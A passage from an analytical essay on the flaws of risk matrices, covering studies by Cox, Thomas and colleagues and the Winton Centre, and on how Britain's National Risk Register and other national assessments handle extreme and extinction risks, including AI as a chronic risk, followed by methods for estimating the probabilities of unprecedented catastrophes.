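Cox's most alarming result concerns risks that are rarer the more severe they are. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out his example. Frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and a 2×2 matrix divides each of them at 0.5. A risk is low if both values are in the lower half, high if both are in the upper half, and medium otherwise. Now suppose that every risk obeys this rule:

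frequency = 0.75 − severity

| Severity | Frequency | Product | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.007 | Medium |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.09 | Medium |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.14 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.09 | Medium |

The matrix rates a risk on this line low if its severity is between 0.25 and 0.5. Every such risk has a product of at least 0.125, and every medium risk has a smaller one, so whenever the matrix rates one risk above another, it is wrong. If severities are spread evenly along the line, the matrix will rank 44% of random pairs, all wrongly, and tie the other 56%. Tossing a coin to break the ties would get 28% of all pairs right, while ignoring the matrix and tossing a coin for every pair would get 50%. Some of the matrix's errors are large. The first risk in the table is about a twentieth of the size of the low one but gets a higher rating.

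Vatanpour and colleagues expect severe hazards to be rarer in most places where people use matrices, because safety work has concentrated on making them rare. They are probably right, but real risks don't lie on Cox's line. To see whether the problem occurs in practice, they examined twelve infections that Canadians could catch from donated blood, using 1987–1996 estimates of how common each was. The frequencies ranged from less than one in a million to nine in ten. The researchers rated each infection's severity on a scale from 10 to 100,000, and the more severe infections tended to be rarer (rank correlation −0.81).

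On these data the matrix made no ranking errors between colours, since every infection in a higher colour had a larger product than every infection in a lower one. But it hid differences within a colour, as the products of the green infections ranged from 0.003 to 3. Errors appeared only when Vatanpour and colleagues added four hypothetical infections from a curve they had fitted to the data. Two of these were yellow, with products of 0.21 and 0.50, while the real TT virus was green with a product of 3.

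So the study shows that the error is possible but gives no reason to think it is common. It is also a weak test, because the "true" risks depend on the researchers' own severity scale. They treated HIV as a thousand times worse than the Epstein-Barr virus, which most people carry without noticing. Because Epstein-Barr was so much more common among donors, its calculated risk was still 900 times that of HIV. If that seems absurd, the problem is the severity scale, and a fully quantitative assessment would have needed one too.

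### Scores that depend on the scale

Some of the keenest users of risk matrices are in the oil and gas industry. A 2013 conference paper by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel examined how the industry's engineers use them, and the petroleum engineers' magazine JPT summarised it in *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*. They found 527 papers that mentioned risk matrices in an online library of the industry's technical papers, and narrowed these to 30 that were published in 2000 or later, recommended a matrix and showed an example not repeated from another paper. In most of the 30, some red cells represented less risk than some yellow ones.

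Five of the 30 papers used descending scores, in which 1 is the worst rank, and the other 25 used ascending scores. This choice can change the order of the risks, though it shouldn't. On the library's ascending scale, the pipe scores 12 and the fire 5, so the pipe comes first. On a descending scale, the pipe's ranks become 2 and 3, which gives a score of 6, and the fire's become 5 and 1, which gives a score of 5. Low scores are the urgent ones on this scale, so the fire comes first, even though both risks are in the same cells as before.

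Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also varied the width of the bands, using a single multiplier to set where each one began and ended. In most of the scoring schemes they tried, the ranking of the risks changed with the multiplier. The library's ranking would also change if the third money band started at £7,000 instead of £5,000, because the theft would drop from 15 to 10, turn yellow and fall behind the pipe. Nobody could say which boundary was correct, because no theory exists for choosing one.

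Their last new complaint was about distortion. The statistician Edward Tufte's *lie factor* is the size of a change as a graphic shows it, divided by its size in the data. An accurate graphic has a lie factor of 1. None of the 30 papers contained enough numbers to calculate it, which is itself a flaw, but the library's matrix does. From the pipe to the fire, the severity rank rises by 67%, from 3 to 5, while the loss rises by 19,900%, from £20,000 to £4 million, so the lie factor is about 0.003. In a larger example from JPT, a matrix with a top band of "over $20 million" would put a loss of about that size in the same band as one of $50 billion, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout in 2010.

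The formula for the scores varies as much as the bands do. Wall reproduces a US Army matrix in which each cell's score is 0.4 times the likelihood rank plus 0.6 times the severity rank. He describes the score as a product, but the printed scores fit a sum. The Army gives no reason for the weights. With these weights, an "almost never" catastrophe scores 2.8, the same as a "highly likely" event with marginal consequences.

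### Assessors who disagree

Assessors can disagree about which cell of the matrix a risk belongs in. For *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) asked people to rate the hazards of public leisure activities and travel. Different assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and the ratings still varied widely after the assessors had reflected at length and learned more. Ball and Watt traced the disagreement to people's worldviews and beliefs, much as Douglas and Wildavsky would have predicted. If Ball and Watt are right, better training won't remove the disagreement. Yet Britain's National Health Service says a matrix must give consistent results when staff in different jobs use it.

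Some of the disagreement arises because a single risk can cover several outcomes. Suppose the library has a 2% chance of a fire of any kind each year, and nearly all fires would only scorch the kitchen. The 1977 military standard told assessors to judge severity by the worst potential consequence. A trustee who follows that rule but uses the likelihood of any fire puts the risk in the third row and fifth column, for a red score of 15. Another trustee considers only fires that destroy the building and gets a yellow 5. A third considers the typical fire, which costs £800, and gets a green 3, although all three have the same beliefs about fires. Kaplan and Garrick avoided the problem by listing small and large fires as separate scenarios, but a matrix forces people to choose which fire to rate when the register has only one entry for "fire".

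A matrix also leaves out what it would cost to reduce each risk, and better bands and colours would not change that. Suppose new locks would cost £3,000 a year to rent and prevent every theft, while lagging the pipe would cost £200 and halve the chance of a burst. The locks would save £1,800 a year and the lagging £2,000. Trustees who treat the red risks first will spend £3,000 to save £1,800, and may then have nothing left for the pipe. This is why Cox concluded that no one can allocate money effectively from a matrix's categories.

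### Better labels

Matrices are also used to present risks to people who had no part in rating them. The Winton Centre, a group at Cambridge that studied how to communicate evidence, ran two randomised experiments to test how well people understand matrices. On the axes of most matrices used in practice, each band is several times the one before, but the bands are labelled 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Someone who takes the labels literally will think that moving a risk from band 5 to band 4 reduces it no more than moving it from 3 to 2.

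In their first experiment, Sutherland and colleagues showed 1,426 British adults hypothetical flood risks in one of four formats: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a paragraph of text. Participants then answered 18 questions comparing the risks, and the average for each format was between 7.2 and 7.8 correct answers. Only the group shown the matrix with growing cells scored significantly higher than the text group, by half a question.

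The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels on the axes. Half the participants saw 1 to 5, and the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Some had the meaning of each band written on the axes, and others had it in a separate key. These were the average numbers of correct answers out of 18:

| Labels and key | Standard matrix | Growing cells | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
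| 1–5, separate key | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1–5, key on the axes | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1–625, separate key | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1–625, key on the axes | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the labels. Participants with the 1–625 labels got 10.4 questions right, and those with the 1–5 labels got 7.6. Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could read off the new labels, but the advantage remained when the researchers excluded those questions. Participants with the growing cells did not score significantly higher than those with standard ones. *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a leaflet about the research by Sutherland and Protopopescu, compares 7 right answers out of 18 for an ordinary matrix with 11 for their redesign, whose shape the British government used in its 2020 risk register.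 But the redesign changed both the labels and the shape, and participants did almost as well with an ordinary grid that had the new labels.

So did a paragraph of text with the new labels and a separate key, which scored 10.91. That is hard to reconcile with the usual claim that the grid itself makes risks clearer. However, participants saw only one or two risks at a time, and a grid may be more useful for thirty. Most participants had never used a matrix before. Even with the best format, they got more than a third of the questions wrong.

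A matrix's colours can also bias decisions. According to Sutherland and Protopopescu, people in further experiments favoured measures that changed a risk's colour, and the most numerate people were the most biased. At the library, cutting the chance of theft from 30% to 24% would turn a red risk yellow but save only £360 a year, while halving the chance of a burst pipe would save £2,000 without changing the colour. The published study, by Proto, Recchia, Dryhurst and Freeman (2023), quoted in *Color and Risk Evaluation*, warns designers about colour, particularly where no clear numbers separate the categories. Shade may also matter. *Transparent Risks Revisited* (2025) reports evidence that people take darker colours to mean greater risk, although the experiment concerned wildfire risk, not matrices.

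### Which uses survive

Defenders of the matrix mostly accept these criticisms and say that ranking was never its main purpose. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, agrees that matrices can mislead when the people using them are inexperienced or biased. He values them because they keep workshops on track, make priorities somewhat more consistent, present complicated data concisely and provoke discussion, which he thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating. Vatanpour and colleagues would also keep matrices, provided that the result informs a decision and does not replace it. Even Cox asks only that people use matrices cautiously and explain the judgements behind the colours.

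A risk matrix is useful for prompting discussion. If one trustee rates the risk of fire green and another rates it red, they will soon discover that they were imagining different fires. They could then discard the scores. But people usually keep them, and a score stays in the risk register after everyone has forgotten how uncertain it was.

Informative numbers helped the Winton Centre's participants much more than the grid did, which weakens the case for using matrices to communicate risk. If risks are presented in a matrix, the axes should be labelled with real magnitudes.

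Talbot's defence of matrices is weakest when they are used to set priorities, and it is hard to see why the library would need one for that. To choose a cell, the trustees had to decide that the chance of a burst pipe was about 20% and the loss about £20,000. Multiplying those two numbers would have been quicker than finding the cell. The usual reply is that people often have only a feeling that something is "unlikely", and that exact figures would be falsely precise. Krisper suggests writing down a range, such as 5% to 30%, and letting a computer combine the ranges into a curve of possible losses. Wall would have experts model how the losses arise instead of asking them for ratings. Both proposals take more work, and neither helps with a risk that nobody has thought of. Their supporters also still have to show that a committee would make better decisions with them. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel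 looked for the same evidence in favour of matrices and could not find it. But a range would at least record how little the trustees know, which a coloured cell does not.

A matrix can work well as a decision rule if somebody checks the results. Weather services use matrices to set warning levels from the severity of a storm and how certain the forecasters are. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes a framework for doing this and a consistent way to evaluate the warnings. A service that issues warnings all year will find out whether its bands are in the wrong place. In a comment on the Eight to Late post, the engineer Glen Alleman described a similarly disciplined practice in human spaceflight. He said his programme defined the five levels on each axis in specific engineering terms for each type of risk, and a board reviewed the evidence before placing a risk on the grid.

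A risk matrix is also still useful for screening, within limits. Organisations with hundreds of minor hazards need a quick way to set most of them aside. If a matrix satisfies weak consistency and the assessors have chosen the right cells, every risk it colours red is greater than every risk it colours green. Assessors should treat yellow as "not yet known" rather than "medium". Any risk in the highest severity band needs a separate analysis, whatever its colour, because that band has no upper limit.

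## What happens when a risk matrix must hold an extinction risk?

An open-ended top band was a minor problem for the library, where the worst possible fire would cost a few million pounds. It is a much more serious problem when the same band covers both a bad accident and human extinction. Many governments use a matrix to rate national risks, and the British government has published its method in unusual detail.

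Britain's National Risk Register, which dates from 2008, is the public version of a classified assessment. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. Officials place each risk on a 5×5 grid with the same likelihood bands as the library's matrix, from under 0.2% to over 25%. For severity, they score seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, essential services and the economy, and combine the scores into one. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) gave these bands for deaths and cost:

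| Severity | Deaths | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

### An error of 400,000-fold

Suppose the register had to hold two invented risks. One is an accident with a 1% chance of killing 2,000 people. The other is a hazard with a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth. The library's trustees would score them like this, if they counted 1% as part of the 1–5% band:

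| Risk | Chance | Deaths | Score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 1% | 2,000 | 3 × 5 = 15, red | 20 |
| Extinction | 0.1% | 8 billion | 1 × 5 = 5, yellow | 8 million |

The accident scores three times as high as extinction, although its expected loss is 400,000 times smaller. The accident is ten times as likely, but extinction would kill four million times as many people. The grid reflects only the difference in likelihood, because both death tolls fall in the top band. Dropping the scores would not help, because the accident would still lie two columns closer to the grid's dangerous corner.

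Even risks already in the register can far exceed the threshold for the top band. In the pandemic scenario in the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), half the population falls ill and up to 840,000 people die, which is 840 times the number needed for a 5. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials have now raised the loss of drinking water to a 5 as well, after finding that it would disrupt essential services much more than they had thought. The two risks now share a cell. Water may have been rated a 5 for disruption and the pandemic for deaths, but the matrix does not show this difference. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), published by the business continuity industry body BCI, accordingly described them as the two most severe risks facing the country.

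### The bottom band has no floor

The lowest British likelihood band, under 0.2%, has no lower limit. It includes both an extinction hazard with a 1 in 1,000 chance and an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs, which has about a 1 in 20 million chance of hitting Earth in any five-year period. If both would kill everyone, they share a cell even though the expected loss from the first is 20,000 times that from the second. The expected loss in that cell could be anything from almost nothing to 16 million deaths.

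That rules out colouring the whole corner red, the obvious answer to the previous problem. A government that did so would have to treat every imaginable doomsday scenario as urgent, including those that physicists can almost entirely exclude. Its officials would probably learn to ignore the colour or leave these scenarios off the matrix.

### Five years at a time

British officials estimate the chance that an accident or natural hazard will happen at least once in the next five years. For attacks they use two years, because malicious threats change faster. A 4% chance therefore works out to about 2% a year for an attack but about 0.8% a year for a flood, so an attack can be two and a half times as likely in a given year as a flood in the same column.

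The short window is a bigger problem for extinction risks. A hazard with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year has a 0.05% chance over five years and a 1% chance over a century. A government that reassessed it every year for a century would correctly put it in the bottom band each time.

A short window also hides dangers that do not exist yet. If nobody will be able to build a certain virus until 2035, it has no chance of killing anyone by 2031, and an honest assessor would leave it out of this year's register. But some of the defences, such as an international treaty or a new type of vaccine factory, could take longer than five years to put in place, so it would be too late to start on them when the virus first appeared on the grid.

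### One cell for ten opinions

Suppose ten specialists estimate the chance that a new technology will kill everyone within five years. Nine say one in a million, and the tenth says 1%. The median, one in a million, gives an expected loss of 8,000 deaths, while the average, about 0.1%, gives 8 million. Both probabilities fall in the lowest likelihood band, so an official would choose the same cell whichever she used, and nobody reading the register could tell that the specialists disagreed.

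The page for each risk in the 2025 register shows officials' uncertainty as lines extending from the plotted point, but the main matrix shows only a number in a cell. The 2026 edition adds an entry for a mass failure of computer systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the government puts its likelihood anywhere from 1% to over 25% and its impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic. The main matrix shows this risk in one cell, although those ranges cover nine of the 25.

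The government also groups its most sensitive risks and plots each group at the average of its members' scores. A group with one attack that scored 5 for impact and three that scored 3 would appear at 3.5. Averaging therefore hides the worst risk in a group, which is the one planners most need to know about.

### One hazard at a time

Twenty different ways to lose civilisation, each with a 0.1% chance over five years, would all sit in the bottom band. If they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 2%, which is two bands higher. The rating therefore depends on how finely the government divides the list. If it replaced the single entry "engineered pandemic" with a separate entry for each virus, every new entry could rate lower than the original.

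Hazards can also make one another worse. The 2026 guide warns that a national power cut could set off a "domino effect" through water and communications to transport, but the register lists the failure of the power grid and the loss of drinking water separately. Suppose a severe pandemic has a 10% chance in five years and a collapse of the grid has a 2% chance. If they were independent, the chance of both would be 0.2%. If the pandemic kept engineers at home and made a collapse five times as likely, the chance of both would be 1%, and together they might kill far more people than the two would separately. The register has no entry for this combination. Leaving it out is the same mistake as calculating the chance that two pumps both fail without noticing that they share a diesel generator.

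### The reasonable worst case

British officials avoid the 400,000-fold error because they never put extinction on their matrix. They rate one version of each risk, the *reasonable worst-case scenario*, which is the worst plausible version after they discount highly unlikely variations.

According to internal guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), this rule prevents officials from comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. It would have settled the library trustees' argument about which fire to rate. The rule also gives planners something definite to prepare for. The health service can work out what it would need to treat the 1.34 million hospital patients in the 2025 pandemic scenario, but it cannot make a treatment plan for human extinction.

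The rule also removes the part of the risk curve where an extinction risk lies. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a pandemic that kills 840,000 Britons and a 0.1% chance of one that kills 40 million. The expected deaths are 84,000 from the first and 40,000 from the second. An official who discounted the second as a highly unlikely variation would leave out nearly a third of the expected deaths before plotting anything on the matrix.

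Officials can also choose the wrong scenario, as Covid-19 showed. Before 2023 they based the pandemic entry on an influenza-like illness and assumed that a plan for influenza would largely work for other diseases that spread through the air. The 2025 edition describes a more general respiratory disease and lists variations, including a new coronavirus and a sexually transmitted infection.

Finally, officials mainly count harm inside Britain, even when the event happens abroad. The 2025 register includes a limited nuclear war between two other countries, with migration and economic disruption as its main effects on the UK. The war scores 4 for impact and is in the same cell as low temperatures and snow. That placement may be right for a department planning next winter's emergency stocks, but it doesn't show how bad the war would be. According to a footnote, the government keeps a separate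 scenario for a nuclear attack on Britain at a higher classification.

### What the reviews changed

A House of Lords committee examined the system in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). It criticised the government's secrecy and short time horizon, and wanted more attention to unlikely disasters and to how one crisis can set off another. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* draws seven principles of good practice from a review of the method by engineers. Its recurring themes are that officials should actively explore uncertainty, state their assumptions openly and accept challenges from people with other perspectives.

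The government credited both reviews when it revised the register in 2023. It lengthened the assessment period for accidents and natural hazards to five years, and for the first time it based the public register directly on the classified assessment, leaving out only what it considered too sensitive. Since 2025 it has updated individual risks as new evidence arrives instead of waiting for a complete reassessment.

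These changes made the register much easier to check. Without them, nobody outside government could tell that a nuclear war and snow are in the same cell of the matrix. But the top band was still "over 1,000" deaths in 2023 and 2025. It is probably unchanged in the 2026 edition, since Infosecurity Magazine reports that the limit for a "moderate" risk is still 200 deaths.

### More bands, longer windows, separate lists

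The open-ended top band could easily be replaced with seven tenfold bands covering death tolls from 1,000 to 10 billion. An accident that killed 2,000 people would then rank 5 for severity, and extinction would rank 11. Multiplying the severity and likelihood ranks would distort the result, as it did at the library, by scoring the accident 15 and extinction 11. Adding them gives 8 and 12, which correctly places extinction above the accident.

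The likelihood scale also needs extending, and four more tenfold bands would take it from 0.2% down to one in 5 million. Two risks in the same cell could then differ in expected loss by a factor of at most 100, instead of 400,000. But the grid would have nearly a hundred cells, most of them empty. Like the library's trustees, officials who could reliably tell a chance of one in 10,000 from one in 100,000 would have little need for a grid.

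A longer window helps only modestly with rare, steady hazards. Extending it from five years to a hundred multiplies their chance by about 20, which moves them up by less than two of the British bands. It helps more with growing hazards, but only if somebody can forecast the growth. Canada uses two windows. In Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology*, participants vote on the severity of each hazard over the next five years, and a "Future Lens" then covers how the risk might change over thirty. However, the specialists who rate likelihood start from historical data, which do not exist for an unprecedented event.

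The remaining repair is to take extreme risks off the common grid and list them separately. The UK government does something similar. In a report on its response to the Covid-19 inquiry, it describes special boards for catastrophic risks, which can refer problems to a committee of the National Security Council. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments, has also written a plan for each of these risks, with thresholds at which it would take charge.

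A separate list does not show how to divide money between extreme risks and floods, and somebody still has to decide what belongs on it. The register's "catastrophic" category begins at 1,001 deaths, so a list built from it could consist entirely of disasters that almost everyone would survive. But a list with a higher threshold would make somebody responsible for risks that are easy to overlook in an ordinary grid. That probably makes it more useful than the other two repairs, which improve the ratings but don't give anyone the job of acting on them.

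### AI as a chronic risk

Britain has a second public list of risks, but the two lists are divided by how quickly risks unfold, not by how large they are. In 2023 the government restricted the register to *acute* risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response. It moved *chronic* risks, which gradually weaken the economy, security or way of life, into a separate process. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) came out of that process and covers 26 risks, from climate change to skills shortages. The government split the lists because it considered estimates of probability and impact less useful for long-lasting problems that affect whole systems. The chronic analysis therefore relies on systems thinking and studies of possible futures.

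The government lists artificial intelligence as a chronic risk. Its 2023 register named misinformation and lost economic competitiveness among the possible harms. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, July 2026) described large, overlapping risks to the economy, jobs and social trust, and singled out deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images). The 2026 guide keeps the chronic label but says AI can also worsen acute risks, for instance by making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. Each department must now provide evidence of how AI and other chronic risks affect the emergencies it is responsible for.

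This is a sensible way to handle deepfakes and job losses, but it suits a sudden catastrophe badly. Mass deaths caused by an AI system within a week would be an acute event by the government's own definition, yet the government lists AI among gradual pressures, with no likelihood or impact scores. The classified assessment may cover such an event, and an invented score would be no improvement. But when risks are divided by speed, the people responsible for each list can easily assume that the other list covers the case.

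Scenarios are one way to plan for AI without scoring its risks. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the office's 2023 scenarios to help policymakers plan while the technology's future is highly uncertain. The office says they are not government policy. Planners can use scenarios to test whether a plan would work in several different futures, but not to decide how much effort to spend preparing for each one.

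### An assessment that starts with catastrophes

The United States has tried a separate list with a high threshold for inclusion. In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required an assessment of risks that could seriously harm or set back human civilisation on a global scale. The Department of Homeland Security commissioned the assessment from RAND, a research organisation. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), by Henry Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues, covers six threats: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

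Every entry had to be a potential global catastrophe, so none had to be compared with smaller hazards such as snow. Willis and his colleagues described how each catastrophe could happen, what it might do, how good the evidence was, and whether the risk was likely to change in the next decade. They concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising. Their account of AI includes damage to governments, economies and infrastructure, and the possibility that people lose control over their own future. They also considered how AI could increase the danger from other threats, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

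Assessing the evidence separately from the risk is close to what Aven asks for, and it matters here because the evidence is so uneven. Astronomers can count craters and track asteroids, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes. In a matrix, estimates for the two risks would look equally solid. A drawback of RAND's approach is that readers deciding whether to spend the next billion dollars on pandemics or on AI get a description of both risks but must weigh them themselves. The list also largely follows the threats that Congress had in mind, so it is poorly suited to finding threats beyond those six.

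### What national assessments leave out

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, researchers in New Zealand, looked at national risk assessments more generally in *Assumptions, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic/Existential Risk* (2023). They found that governments rarely justify the assumptions behind their rankings and leave out almost all of the largest risks. Using a demonstration set of risks, they showed that the results depended on the time horizon, the discount rate (how much less a future harm counts than a present one), the choice of scenario and the rule for making decisions.

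Governments can rank the same risks very differently using decision rules that could all be called objective. In an invented example, a country of five million people has a river that floods once in ten years on average and kills 50 people each time. It also faces a global catastrophe that would kill everyone and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. A government that ranks risks by likelihood puts the flood first. One that ranks them by expected deaths puts the catastrophe first, at 50 a year against the flood's five. One that ignores any risk with less than a 0.01% chance of happening in the next five years leaves out the catastrophe, whose chance over that period is 0.005%.

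Boyd and Wilson then argued for including such risks, using assumptions that weakened their own case. They discounted future harm heavily and counted only people alive at the time of the event, yet still found that global catastrophes deserve much more attention than their absence from national registers suggests. Their argument is therefore hard to dismiss as a philosophical preference about future generations, but it does depend on the probabilities they used, which are among the least certain numbers in the subject.

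Most countries cannot stop a nuclear war or a supervolcano, but they can prepare for the effects. Britain includes Icelandic eruptions in its register for this reason. Boyd and Wilson propose that governments discuss their assumptions openly with experts and the public, using an interactive tool that shows how changing an assumption affects the ranking. This would at least expose a cut-off like the one in the example, but it would not guarantee a better one, because an informed public might also prefer to spend the money on floods.

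### Starting from what would fail

The matrix, the RAND assessment and most registers begin with a list of hazards. In *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), Shahar Avin, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues instead start by breaking each catastrophe into three parts: a critical system pushed past its limits, a way for the damage to spread around the world, and a failure to prevent or contain it. Critical systems range from the human body to the climate and the networks that distribute food. Damage can spread through natural processes such as winds, through human-built networks, or through things that copy themselves, such as viruses and computer code. Prevention can fail because of individuals, groups or institutions, or because no institution covers the problem.

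In a huge volcanic eruption, the critical system is agriculture. The damage spreads because particles high in the atmosphere travel around the world and dim the sun. No one can stop the eruption, so the failure of prevention would be a lack of stored food and of any agreement to share it. A large nuclear war could do similar harm through soot from burning cities. In a risk register, the two hazards would go to different departments and be rated in different cells. When hazards are classified by critical system and means of spreading, these two share both, so a method of producing food without much sunlight would help with either.

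Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas made a related argument in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018). Researchers who study ordinary disasters distinguish the hazard from *vulnerability* (how badly it would affect the people and systems it reaches) and *exposure* (how many of them it reaches). An earthquake in an empty desert is not a disaster, because nobody is exposed to it. Liu, Lauta and Maas argue that research on existential risk has concentrated on hazards, especially spectacular ones, and neglected vulnerability and exposure. Civilisation might end in a "boring" way, through a moderate shock to a society that had become too fragile to absorb it.

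Suppose, with invented numbers, that in any year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an eruption large enough to ruin harvests, that it would affect the food supply of six billion people, and that one in ten of them would starve. The expected loss is 600,000 deaths a year. Nobody can change the chance of an eruption, but if governments stored enough grain to cut the proportion who starve to one in fifty, the expected loss would fall to 120,000 deaths a year. An assessor who asks only how likely the eruption is will miss the part of the risk that people can reduce.

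The United Nations has taken up the same line of thought. Its disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council, an association of scientific bodies, had already compiled a list of 302 hazards. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) examines which hazards could grow into a global or existential catastrophe and what would drive the escalation. Whether an outbreak in one town becomes a pandemic, for example, depends on how people travel, how soon doctors notice it and whether governments cooperate. This approach corrects one fault of the matrix, because an assessor has to consider what an event could lead to instead of fixing its severity at the start.

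None of these schemes provides probabilities, so, like Leveson's list of dangerous commands, they cannot set priorities by themselves. Vulnerability is also hard to measure before a disaster reveals it. Grain stores would help little against some hazards. If we reduce one weakness, an intelligent enemy determined to kill the survivors may just exploit another. The schemes are most useful for finding scenarios that a list of hazards would miss and precautions that work against several dangers.

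British officials already do some of this. They accept that no register can include every risk, so they plan for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of power and water. But they still base the scale of those plans on the reasonable worst cases. A country prepared for several days without electricity would fare better in a global catastrophe than an unprepared one, but its generators would run out of fuel long before harvests recovered.

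## Can the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe be estimated?

A government can weigh a flood against a global catastrophe only if somebody gives it a probability for the catastrophe. SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox, in a chapter of Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), reviewed 67 attempts to supply one, covering 13 kinds of hazard, and graded the methods behind them. The grades are informal. These are the main ones:

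| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness for policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Adapting a large scientific model | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
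| Structured questioning of experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |

No method does well on every criterion. Adapting a large scientific model is the most rigorous method, but it works only where such a model exists, as it does for the climate and for influenza. Nearly half the sources in the review, including every one on AI, relied at least partly on opinion.

### Zero events in eighty years

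Critics of the Reactor Safety Study complained that no list of scenarios is complete. Kaplan and Garrick imagine a critic who worries only about the accidents that nobody has thought of. They concede the point, but add that the objection applies equally to whatever a country would build instead of reactors. They propose adding a line labelled "other" to the table of scenarios and asking what probability to assign it. Analysts always have some evidence for this estimate, because anything that had already happened would be listed as its own scenario, so nothing in the "other" category has happened yet.

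Kaplan and Garrick would weigh that evidence with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Its value depends on how long the quiet period has lasted. If an event has a constant yearly rate μ, the chance of n years without it is e^(−μn). Suppose we reject any rate that would give the quiet record less than a one-in-twenty chance. The highest rate left is then:

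e^(−μn) = 0.05, so μ ≈ 3/n

If an event has not happened in n years, the statistical "rule of three" puts the upper limit on its annual rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. No two countries have fought a nuclear war with each other in the eighty years since 1945. A rate of zero fits that record best, but the rule allows a rate of up to 3/80, or 3.75% a year. At that rate, the chance of such a war within a century would be about 98%.

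Between those extremes, the answer depends mostly on what the analyst believed beforehand. Someone who in 1945 thought a yearly rate of 1% and a yearly rate of 1 in 10,000 equally likely should, after eighty years without a catastrophe, have lowered her confidence in the higher rate only from 50% to 31%. New technologies have even shorter records, which rule out less. For a technology that has existed for three years without causing a catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 100% a year.

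The "other" line also needs a consequence, and nobody can say how many people an unimagined accident would kill.

### Near misses and chains of events

Near misses can add information, as precursors do for reactors. Beard, Rowe and Fox give the example of asteroids of a size that hits the Earth once every 250 years on average. A century of records will probably contain no hits, but astronomers can estimate the rate from the asteroids that passed close by.

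Researchers have tried the same with nuclear war. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* estimates the danger with a Bayesian analysis, and justifies its starting assumptions with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and two scares in 1983: a false alarm in the Soviet missile-warning system, and a NATO exercise, Able Archer, that alarmed Soviet leaders. But nobody can measure how close a crisis came to war the way astronomers can measure how far away an asteroid passed. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 between one in three and even. If he was right, the risk from that crisis alone, spread over eighty years, averages 0.4% to 0.6% a year. A historian who thinks the odds were 1 in 100 would get a figure at least thirty times lower.

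Another approach is to break the catastrophe into a chain of more ordinary events and multiply their probabilities, as engineers do with event trees. Two groups of scientists did this for experiments that make influenza viruses more dangerous. Both used the same simple model, in which someone in the laboratory catches the virus and the safeguards then fail to contain it. The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million, according to Beard, Rowe and Fox. A model that simple can't settle a disagreement, because each side can choose inputs that give the answer it expected.

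### What survivors can learn from surviving

Quiet years are also harder to interpret when the event would leave nobody to record it. Imagine a thousand planets, each with a 50% chance per century of an accident that kills all its inhabitants. After ten centuries, about one planet still has historians, and they find no accident in their records. Historians on a safe planet would find the same. This effect is called *observation selection*, and it arises because only survivors can study the records. The problem is much smaller for catastrophes with many survivors. For example, if a nuclear war had killed half of humanity in 1962, the survivors would have a record of it.

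Some philosophers have tried to forecast extinction from humanity's age alone, using the doomsday argument. If the present is a random moment in human history, there is a 2.5% chance that it falls in the last fortieth. A species 200,000 years old would therefore have a 97.5% chance of lasting at least another 5,100 years. Versions with other assumptions give up to a 20% chance of extinction within a century. Beard, Rowe and Fox grade such arguments very low for rigour, but accept that the arguments could supply a starting probability to revise with evidence.

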